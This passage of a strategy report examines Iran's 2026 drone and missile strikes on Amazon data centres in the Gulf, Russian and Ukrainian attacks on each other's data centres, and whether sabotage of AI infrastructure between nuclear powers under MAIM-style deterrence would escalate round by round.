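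In the CNN interview, as quoted in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026), Rezaei said, "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers." He evidently did not think Iran had hit any yet. The sites damaged in March were general-purpose cloud centres, although such centres can also run AI models.

### Whether there was a threshold to cross

According to RUSI, 1 March was the first time anyone used physical force against public cloud infrastructure, meaning computing that a company rents to any customer. Kahn reports a broader belief that no one had deliberately bombed a data centre in a war before. Soliman disputes this broader claim, saying that Russia and Ukraine treated each other's data centres as strategic targets from the start of their war, so RUSI's narrower claim is safer.

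The fact that these were the first such strikes does not show that they broke a threshold. "No data centres" would be simple enough to serve as one of Schelling's limits, like "no gas", but armed forces rent space in the same clouds as banks and delivery companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the American military. The companies do not publish lists of their customers or where each one's data is stored, and they can move work between countries. Andrew Reddie, a public-policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres are not labelled as holding military data.

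A rule that protected only civilian data centres would therefore be closer to "some gas", because an attacker could not tell which buildings the rule covered and could always claim that the one it hit was military. Existing law is similarly hard to apply. According to RUSI, a site that serves both civilians and an army can be a lawful target only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians, and an attacker who does not know what is inside can hardly judge that.

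Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington itself had removed the line between civilian and military infrastructure. The United States made Gulf states give up Chinese technology in return for American chips, and its forces used AWS while bombing Iran, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence work. This explains why Iran saw Amazon as an enemy supplier, but it does not show that the data centres Iran hit were doing any of this work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they were, and Kahn reports that no outsider has since been able to establish it.

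Iran's strikes on data centres in March were new, but they did not break a strong shared expectation against such attacks. Because the threshold was already weak, the later strikes provide only limited evidence about whether it eroded.

### Whether later strikes came more easily

Judged by the signs of normalization set out at the start, the record is thin and mostly negative.

Iran first hit data centres after an attack that had killed its head of state. In July it cited a smaller provocation, the bombing of one unfinished power plant. But by then American aircraft were bombing Iran every night and the IRGC was firing at American bases in Bahrain anyway, so adding an Amazon site to the night's targets was a small decision. The IRGC said that it had attacked air defences and radars in Bahrain in the same operation.

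The longest gap between attacks came last. About three weeks separated the first strikes from the disruption of 23 March, and the next reported strike came little more than a week later, but the July attack came almost four months after that. These intervals reflect the ceasefire more than any change in Iran's willingness to attack. Iran hit the first sites without warning and only afterwards published lists and deadlines, which is the opposite of the order normalization implies.

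Public reaction seems to have become quieter. In March AWS described the damage in some detail within two days. Three weeks later it confirmed a disruption without specifying the place or any damage, according to AFP's *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In July AWS made no comment, and the American and Bahraini governments were also silent about that month's claim. They may have grown used to the attacks, but a strike on a data centre with no customers left would also draw less reaction because it wouldn't interrupt services such as banking. Insurers had not grown used to the attacks. By August the cost of insuring data centres was rising steeply, and CNN reported that some insurers would not take on certain risks.

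### Whether the strikes grew

| Attack | Weapons | Amazon sites | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones | Two in the UAE, one in Bahrain | Confirmed at all three |
| 23 March | Drones | Bahrain | Disruption confirmed, without details |
| Reported 1 April | Not specified | Bahrain | Second zone lost in April |
| 21 July | Cruise missiles, according to the IRGC | Bahrain | No new damage confirmed |

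The strikes do not resemble a contest in which each side has to outdo the last attack. The only clear escalation was Iran's use of heavier weapons in July, and that depends on the IRGC's account being true. The number of sites fell from three to one, and Iran did not attack a new company, a new country or an AI campus. If the strike on the Iranian bank was an American reply, as CNN says, the United States hit one site after three had been damaged.

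The total damage still grew. One disabled zone in Bahrain became two, and AWS later said the harm had spread beyond what its backup arrangements could withstand. In the simple rule for growing strikes, this corresponds to a multiple of 1 or less, where each strike is no larger than the one before but the sum keeps rising. Repeated strikes of the same or smaller size can push a system past the point where it recovers, so someone who looked only at the outages might mistakenly conclude that the strikes had become more powerful.

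Iran's threats, by contrast, grew at nearly every step. Iran first listed 29 facilities, then named 18 companies, then a $30 billion campus, and by November it was threatening the savings of every American family. The pressure to exceed earlier steps appeared in Iran's rhetoric, much as it did in its 2024 promises of a "much larger" operation.

### Whether they were symbolic

Observers often called the attacks symbolic. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Anadolu Agency that Iran was trying to hit the tech industry as "the symbolic heart of US-Gulf cooperation". Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations called the threats "highly symbolic and strategic" in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*. Both were referring to what the targets stood for, not to the scale of the strikes.

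The March strikes were part of a large wartime bombardment, and there is no sign that Iran tried to limit the harm, so they were not symbolic retaliation. Soliman reports that Iran had fired 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, of which 403 got through. The two direct hits on data centres in the UAE were about half of one per cent of those 403. CNN describes the attacks on data centres as part of Iran's wider effort to answer military force with economic pain.

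RUSI suggests three purposes that could have operated together. Iran may have wanted to harm the Gulf states, whose plans for life after oil depend on a reputation for safety, and American technology companies, whose shares support the American stock market. It may also have hoped to interrupt military computing, or at least to find out whether the strikes had any military effect. Fars gave a version of this second purpose as the official reason. Finally, Iran may have wanted ordinary people to feel the war when their payments failed. Since Iran could not have known what the sites were running, RUSI thinks the strikes served militarily mostly as a message to anyone who supports American forces.

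The earlier strikes therefore combined messaging with damage, as True Promise did in April 2024, but with more weight on damage. The July attack comes much closer to symbolic retaliation. AWS's public status page showed that the Bahrain region was unavailable, so Iran could have known that the site had little left to interrupt. It could announce that it had destroyed an American company's "central" infrastructure and link this to Darkhovin, while adding very little to the economic harm already done. The IRGC's motives are not on record, and it may instead have wanted to prevent repairs, but a target that sounds important and is already out of use suits a government that needs to be seen retaliating.

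### Outages, lost data and Amazon's accounts

The March strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery and ride-hailing apps, and business software across the Gulf, in many cases for more than a day. Few people outside the region noticed. AWS software faults have disrupted services around the world in the past, but physical damage does not spread in the same way, and Chan described the disruption from the strikes as localised and limited.

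The lasting harm emerged slowly, as with the brain injuries at Ain al-Asad. In early March AWS reported progress in restoring the UAE sites. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, while work on the other two continued. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved, using backups or copying what they could still reach. AWS said it was replacing equipment in the UAE and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

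Iranian state media quickly took credit for the losses in PressTV's *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026). Amazon's own evidence supported the claim, whereas in 2020 and 2024 Iran had claimed heavy damage that its missiles had not done.

The attacks did little to hurt Amazon, though. Haranas reports that AWS's revenue was $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record annual pace, even though its Bahrain region was offline for most of the quarter. The company planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure that year. The attacks mainly hurt customers in the Gulf, many of whom had nothing to do with the war.

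### Whether Iran's aim failed

Soliman argues that the attacks were meant to make investors hesitate about the Gulf's AI projects and that "it did not work". He says the Gulf has three advantages that drones can't remove: governments with money to commit for decades, some of the cheapest energy in the world, and proximity to hundreds of millions of users. A signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the eastern United States. He adds that threatened states often invest more in a strategic industry, as Taiwan did in semiconductors.

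Some evidence supports him. The investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data centre project with Qatar would go ahead. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June also expected major companies to stay. In September, Reuters found that the first phase of Stargate UAE was still continuing, with 200 megawatts due to start operating in 2026.

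But Soliman was writing in May, before the fighting resumed and before AWS gave up on the lost data. Even then, he noted that the big American cloud companies had said little about their plans and that some were waiting to see what happened. By his own account, Iran wanted this kind of hesitation. The comparison with Taiwan is also imperfect, because Taiwan's chip industry grew under the threat of an attack that never came, whereas Iran has already hit the Gulf's data centres.

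Reuters reported in September, citing six people, that the UAE is revising its plan for the full campus. The original design put 5 gigawatts of computing on one 26-square-kilometre site. Officials now expect to spread most of it around the country, and they are considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Soliman had recommended much the same precautions, so they are consistent with his view that the projects will survive, but they will probably make the projects more expensive.

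The other concerns OpenAI, which Emirati and American officials had announced as the campus's first tenant, taking a fifth of its eventual capacity. In September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to a summary by Tom's Hardware, that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. Even if the deal has stalled, the war may not be the reason. Leases of this size can fall through over price, export licences or the tenant's finances, and no one has said publicly why this one remains unsigned.

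Soliman is right that Iran's strikes have so far failed to end the Gulf's AI plans, but they have probably made those plans somewhat slower and more expensive. Whether Iran sees that as a success depends on which of these it wanted. This matters for the next war because a government that thinks its attacks worked has a reason other than retaliation to repeat them.

### Whether others will follow

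RUSI warns that other states may copy Iran. This is consistent with Soliman's view on investment, since RUSI agrees that the reasons for building in the Gulf remain, and Soliman calls the strikes "a preview of what is to come". Winter-Levy, quoted by Kahn, also expects physical attacks on data centres to become more common, in the Middle East and elsewhere, as AI becomes more important.

This would be normalization spreading from one conflict to others, rather than between the same two enemies. The strike on the Iranian bank could count as an early case, if the United States or Israel chose the target because Iran had hit Amazon. A possible later case is in Russia, where the technology company Yandex said in October that a drone attack had shut down one of its data centres, according to an Al Jazeera headline carried by the Dominican Republic Post. Ukraine is the obvious suspect. But if Soliman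 is right that both sides in that war had treated data centres as targets since 2022, the attack might have happened even without a precedent from the Gulf.

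## Whether strikes on AI infrastructure between major powers would grow round by round

Iran's strikes on Amazon did little to slow American AI research. If the United States or China attacked the other's data centres, the aim might be to slow the rival's AI research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper argues that a state with sole control of it could dominate every rival, and that the rivals would threaten to sabotage the project before it got that far. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The possible sabotage ranges from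 covert operations that spoil a training run to physical damage that disables the infrastructure, according to a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of the earlier paper and explain how its proposal would keep sabotage limited. They say governments should tell each other in advance how they would escalate sabotage step by step, discuss their red lines (what this report calls thresholds), and let others verify what their data centres are doing. Governments should also avoid protecting those sites in ways that look like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence. The main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. If talks fail to make a red line clear, Hendrycks and Khoja say, "early escalations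 themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed".

Under MAIM, a worried state escalates deliberately, starting with something mild and doing more each time its rival carries on. But this escalation comes from one side, and Hendrycks and Khoja say little about a rival that hits back after each step. They regard MAIM as preemption, which does not depend on retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

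The comparison with Iran looked stronger in September 2025 than it does now. Five months later the United States attacked Iran again on a far larger scale, and Iran's mild reply to the first bombing had helped persuade Trump that he could attack again. The comparison is also limited because China, unlike Iran, can bomb American territory.

### What critics expect from repeated sabotage

Mazarr restates objections he made with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller in a 2025 RAND paper. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

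Another objection in the RAND paper, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, matters more for repeated rounds. The paper argues that a state that halts its project under threat loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. The threatening state would then have to strike, and perhaps strike again once its rival had rebuilt.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful, because it would force the rival to spend on protection and to show how determined it was. Others could then justifiably "consider sober next steps". This fairly answers the charge that MAIM would achieve nothing, but it is a weak answer to the worry about escalation, since the next steps would presumably be larger strikes.

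Other critics doubt that the two sides would understand the same threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal in its current form does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* addresses the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise the objection as being that states sabotaging each other's AI could not count on retaliation or on knowing who attacked, as nuclear powers can.

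RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game, starting with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both sabotage. Adding either repeated play or preemptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse.

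The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation. A player who will meet the same opponent again has a reason to cooperate now, and Leng's models of recurring crises favoured matching the other side for much the same reason. One likely explanation for the result is that a race can end. If the winner can no longer be punished, the prospect of later retaliation does little to restrain it.

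Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that the risk of escalation also rises in an unrestrained race. But it still counts escalation as a substantial drawback of deterrence, and adds that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it.

### Russia and Ukraine, autumn 2026

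Russia and Ukraine have recently traded strikes on data centres, including some that train AI. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports an assessment that Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres increased from mid-September, as Moscow looked for other ways to win after battlefield setbacks. Ukraine began hitting Russian data centres three weeks later.

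| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damaged, with services moved to backup sites |
| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shut down, interrupting several television channels |
| 8–11 October | Ukraine | Three Yandex sites | Two shut down and one partly disabled |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank's AI hub, Balakovo | Not disclosed |
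| 18 October | Ukraine | A site serving VKontakte, St Petersburg | Not disclosed |
| 19 October | Russia | Another Datagroup site | Destroyed beyond repair |

Russia said it was hitting data centres because they handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Kyiv called its attacks on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, retaliation for strikes on similar targets. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes them as the first time Ukraine's air campaign had included data centres. That is hard to reconcile with Soliman's claim that both sides had treated data centres as strategic targets since 2022, and it makes the autumn attacks look more like a threshold giving way. However, no evidence shows that either government was following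 Iran's example.

Ukraine's reply was smaller than Russia's strikes by number of data centres hit, but probably much larger by computing power lost. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) lists eight data centres that Russia had damaged in Kyiv, while Ukraine hit five. One of those five, at Sasovo, housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, including one ranked 19th in the world, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

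The ballistic missile that destroyed the Datagroup site hit a day after the strike in St Petersburg. Russia was already bombarding Kyiv heavily, so the missile may not have been retaliation, although the timing suggests it was. The two countries were in the fifth year of an all-out war, so neither had to decide whether to attack the other's territory for the first time. The exchange is therefore better evidence of the effects of such strikes than of how rivals at peace would behave.

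### A hypothetical exchange in three rounds

Suppose states A and B both have nuclear weapons, and B is four months ahead in developing AI that can do its own research. A fears that B's lead will soon become permanent. Nobody could measure the lead this precisely, but counting it in months shows how each choice would change it.

In the first round, A openly destroys B's main training site at night, killing nobody and setting B back by six months. B makes a visible but limited reply, disabling a substation that powers one of A's sites and setting A back by one month. In the second round, A must decide whether to answer.

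| Event | Delay caused | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before any strike | None | B, by 4 months |
| A destroys B's training site | 6 months to B | A, by 2 months |
| B disables A's substation | 1 month to A | A, by 1 month |
| Then either A stops | None | A, by 1 month |
| or A matches | 1 month to B | A, by 2 months |
| or A exceeds | 3 months to B | A, by 4 months |

Stopping is the easiest choice for A, because it has removed the lead it feared and B's reply did little damage. But A would have to leave an open attack on its own soil unanswered and trust that B had finished. Trump made a similar choice after Iran fired on the US base at Al Udeid in June 2025, although that base is in Qatar, not on American soil.

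Matching a strike is hard. A would need to know how much it had lost with the substation, find a target in B worth about the same, and damage it by the right amount. B would also have to recognise the strike as a match.

A larger strike takes less skill than an equal one, since A only has to pick a bigger target. But it would put A four months ahead. A had thought a lead of that size worth a war to prevent, so by the same reasoning B should now attack in earnest.

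B's choice in the first round was worse than any of these. Matching A's strike in full, as Schelling's idea of a fitting punishment suggests, would have delayed A by six months and restored B's four-month lead. That lead was what made A attack in the first place. A reply that delayed A by two months would have left them level and might have satisfied A, but B would have had to give up its lead for good. Iran could ignore the strike near Isfahan in April 2024 because it had lost only a radar and some pride, but ignoring A's strike would have left B two months behind.

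Suppose A stops and B rebuilds. If B gains one month on A every three months, it will be four months ahead again after 15 months, and A will face its original problem. By then B will have spread out its computers or put them behind air defences, so A will need a heavier attack to cause the same six-month delay. The third round would therefore open with a larger strike than the first, even if neither government cared about looking forceful. Someone who counted only missiles would mistake this for pressure to exceed the previous strike.

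### A real loss in a race

The main reason to expect strikes to grow is what the first one would destroy. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. The danger depends on how far behind China is, so staying close behind might be safe. A government that believes this cannot treat the loss of its main training site as merely symbolic.

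Mazarr thinks the belief is mistaken. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one country absolute control. He adds that most reports of Chinese official thinking show no fear of an approaching strategic defeat. If he is right, B could absorb the loss of one site.

But fear could still grow if AI progress sped up. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, judges that existing AI systems have crossed important capability thresholds and that the next ones will almost certainly have transformative effects. A real loss therefore makes a larger retaliatory strike much more likely if leaders think the race is nearly over, but only slightly more likely if they expect it to last for decades.

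Giving warning would also help less than it did at Ain al-Asad in 2020, when the Americans could fly their aircraft out. Staff could leave a data centre after a warning, but the machines would still be lost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* points out that data centres cannot move when threatened.

An attack that destroys only computers should still provoke less public demand for revenge than one that kills staff, since a death increased support for escalation in Dafoe and colleagues' survey. This moderately favours restraint. Nobody was injured at Sasovo, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Long outages could weaken the effect, however, since the loss of Yandex's services stopped payments, taxi rides and online orders across Russia.

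### No agreed measure of damage

Two identical strikes on data centres can do very different harm, depending on where a country keeps its data and whether it can replace its chips. Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the effect of Russian attacks, Associated Press reports. Russian law, by contrast, requires companies to keep their data in Russia. Yandex restored most of its main cloud services within days by using other sites, but the damage to its AI work may last for years because sanctions and a worldwide shortage make the chips hard to replace. A country that can buy new chips would lose time and money from the same damage.

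After an attack by A, B would also have reasons to hide how much it had lost. It might exaggerate the damage so that A thinks it has done enough, or play the damage down to look strong. A would then not know whether it had set B back six months or six weeks, and if it was still afraid, it might strike again to make sure.

The difficulty of comparing damage moderately favours growth. Force grew even when people were trying to match a push on the finger, and two governments would find it much harder to judge whether a burnt supercomputer was equal to a disabled substation. But that difficulty could also help restrain them. In April 2024 Iran and Israel could each claim success, partly because nobody could force them to agree on how their strikes compared.

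### Sites abroad and sites owned by companies

Companies own many large data centres, some of them in third countries. If a rival power hit an American company's site in the Gulf, it would not be attacking American territory. Washington could respond in the same region, or treat the attack as the company's loss and do nothing. The United States and Iran exchanged strikes in Iraq in January 2020, and keeping the exchange there probably helped both governments to stop.

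The same features make a first attack easier to order. A planner who would hesitate to bomb Texas might approve a strike on a half-built campus in a desert emirate, and the next strike might then seem ordinary. The host country could also be drawn in, as Bahrain and the UAE were in 2026. Foreign and private ownership therefore favours restraint in the size of strikes (moderate confidence) but probably makes them more frequent. Strikes would then become normal without pressure for each to be larger than the last.

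The advantage disappears if a country trains its best models at the site abroad, because losing that site would set the country back as many months as losing one at home.

### Sabotage that nobody admits

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation from cyberattacks to "model poisoning", which means secretly corrupting a system, and then to the destruction of data centres and chip supply chains. The attacker could deny the earlier steps. When an attack stays secret, the government that was hit has no audience to impress by striking back harder. Secrecy helped Iran hold back after the 2022 strike on a drone base and the strike near Isfahan.

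On this evidence, deniability favours restraint fairly strongly, as long as the secret holds. But it fits badly with deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja say both that MAIM works whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur and that early sabotage sends a message. A state can fear sabotage in general without knowing who did it. But if B's engineers blame a failed training run on a software fault, B has received no message, and A may feel it has to do something more obvious.

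The opposite mistake, taking an ordinary fault for sabotage, is more dangerous because B might retaliate for an attack that never happened. A third party could also cause the damage deliberately. Panda revives the problem of "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third party provokes a crisis between two nuclear states because it expects to gain. Strategists usually imagined that party as a small nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. A government might not wait for proof of what damaged a supercomputer, just as Trump did not wait for the investigation of the helicopter crash in June 2026.

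### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons would probably limit how large the strikes grew. Each side could destroy the other, so both would have reason to stop well short of an attack that looked like the start of a general war. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, which makes the threat of a full campaign hard to believe.

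Hundreds of strikes might not be necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced training depends on a few enormous sites that are difficult to put underground. Yandex lost three of its six data centres to drones in four days. But such attacks may be harder between the United States and China, which are separated by an ocean, than between Ukraine and Russia, which share a border.

India's ever deeper strikes on Pakistan show that nuclear deterrence still allows a lot of escalation below the nuclear level. Hendrycks and Khoja also believe that a state with superintelligence might be able to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and a rival that expected this would have a reason to act while its weapons still worked. Nuclear weapons therefore strongly discourage very large strikes but only weakly discourage small ones, and they make any failure of restraint far worse.

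Outside pressure, mostly American, helped to limit or end several of the earlier exchanges, but no outside government has that much influence over both Washington and Beijing. Without this pressure, one of the main restraints of 2024 would be missing, which is about as strong a reason as any on the list to expect the strikes to grow.

### Whether protecting the sites would help

Some of MAIM's critics want to make a first strike less worthwhile. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, hide and defend its own sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want AI systems that can ride out an attack, following the model of the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. According to Mazarr, nuclear peace rested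 on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate.

The hypothetical partly supports them. If A's attack had delayed B by one month instead of six, A would have gained little, and B could have let it pass without losing much. Retaliation could then be symbolic again, as much of it was in April 2024.

Hendrycks and Khoja want AI sites to stay visible and vulnerable because they fear that a heavily protected project would cause panic. They have a point about the period when protection is being built, though not about the period after it is finished. Construction takes years, and a rival that sees it coming may attack before it is complete, much as Israel struck in June 2025 before Iran could rebuild its air defences.
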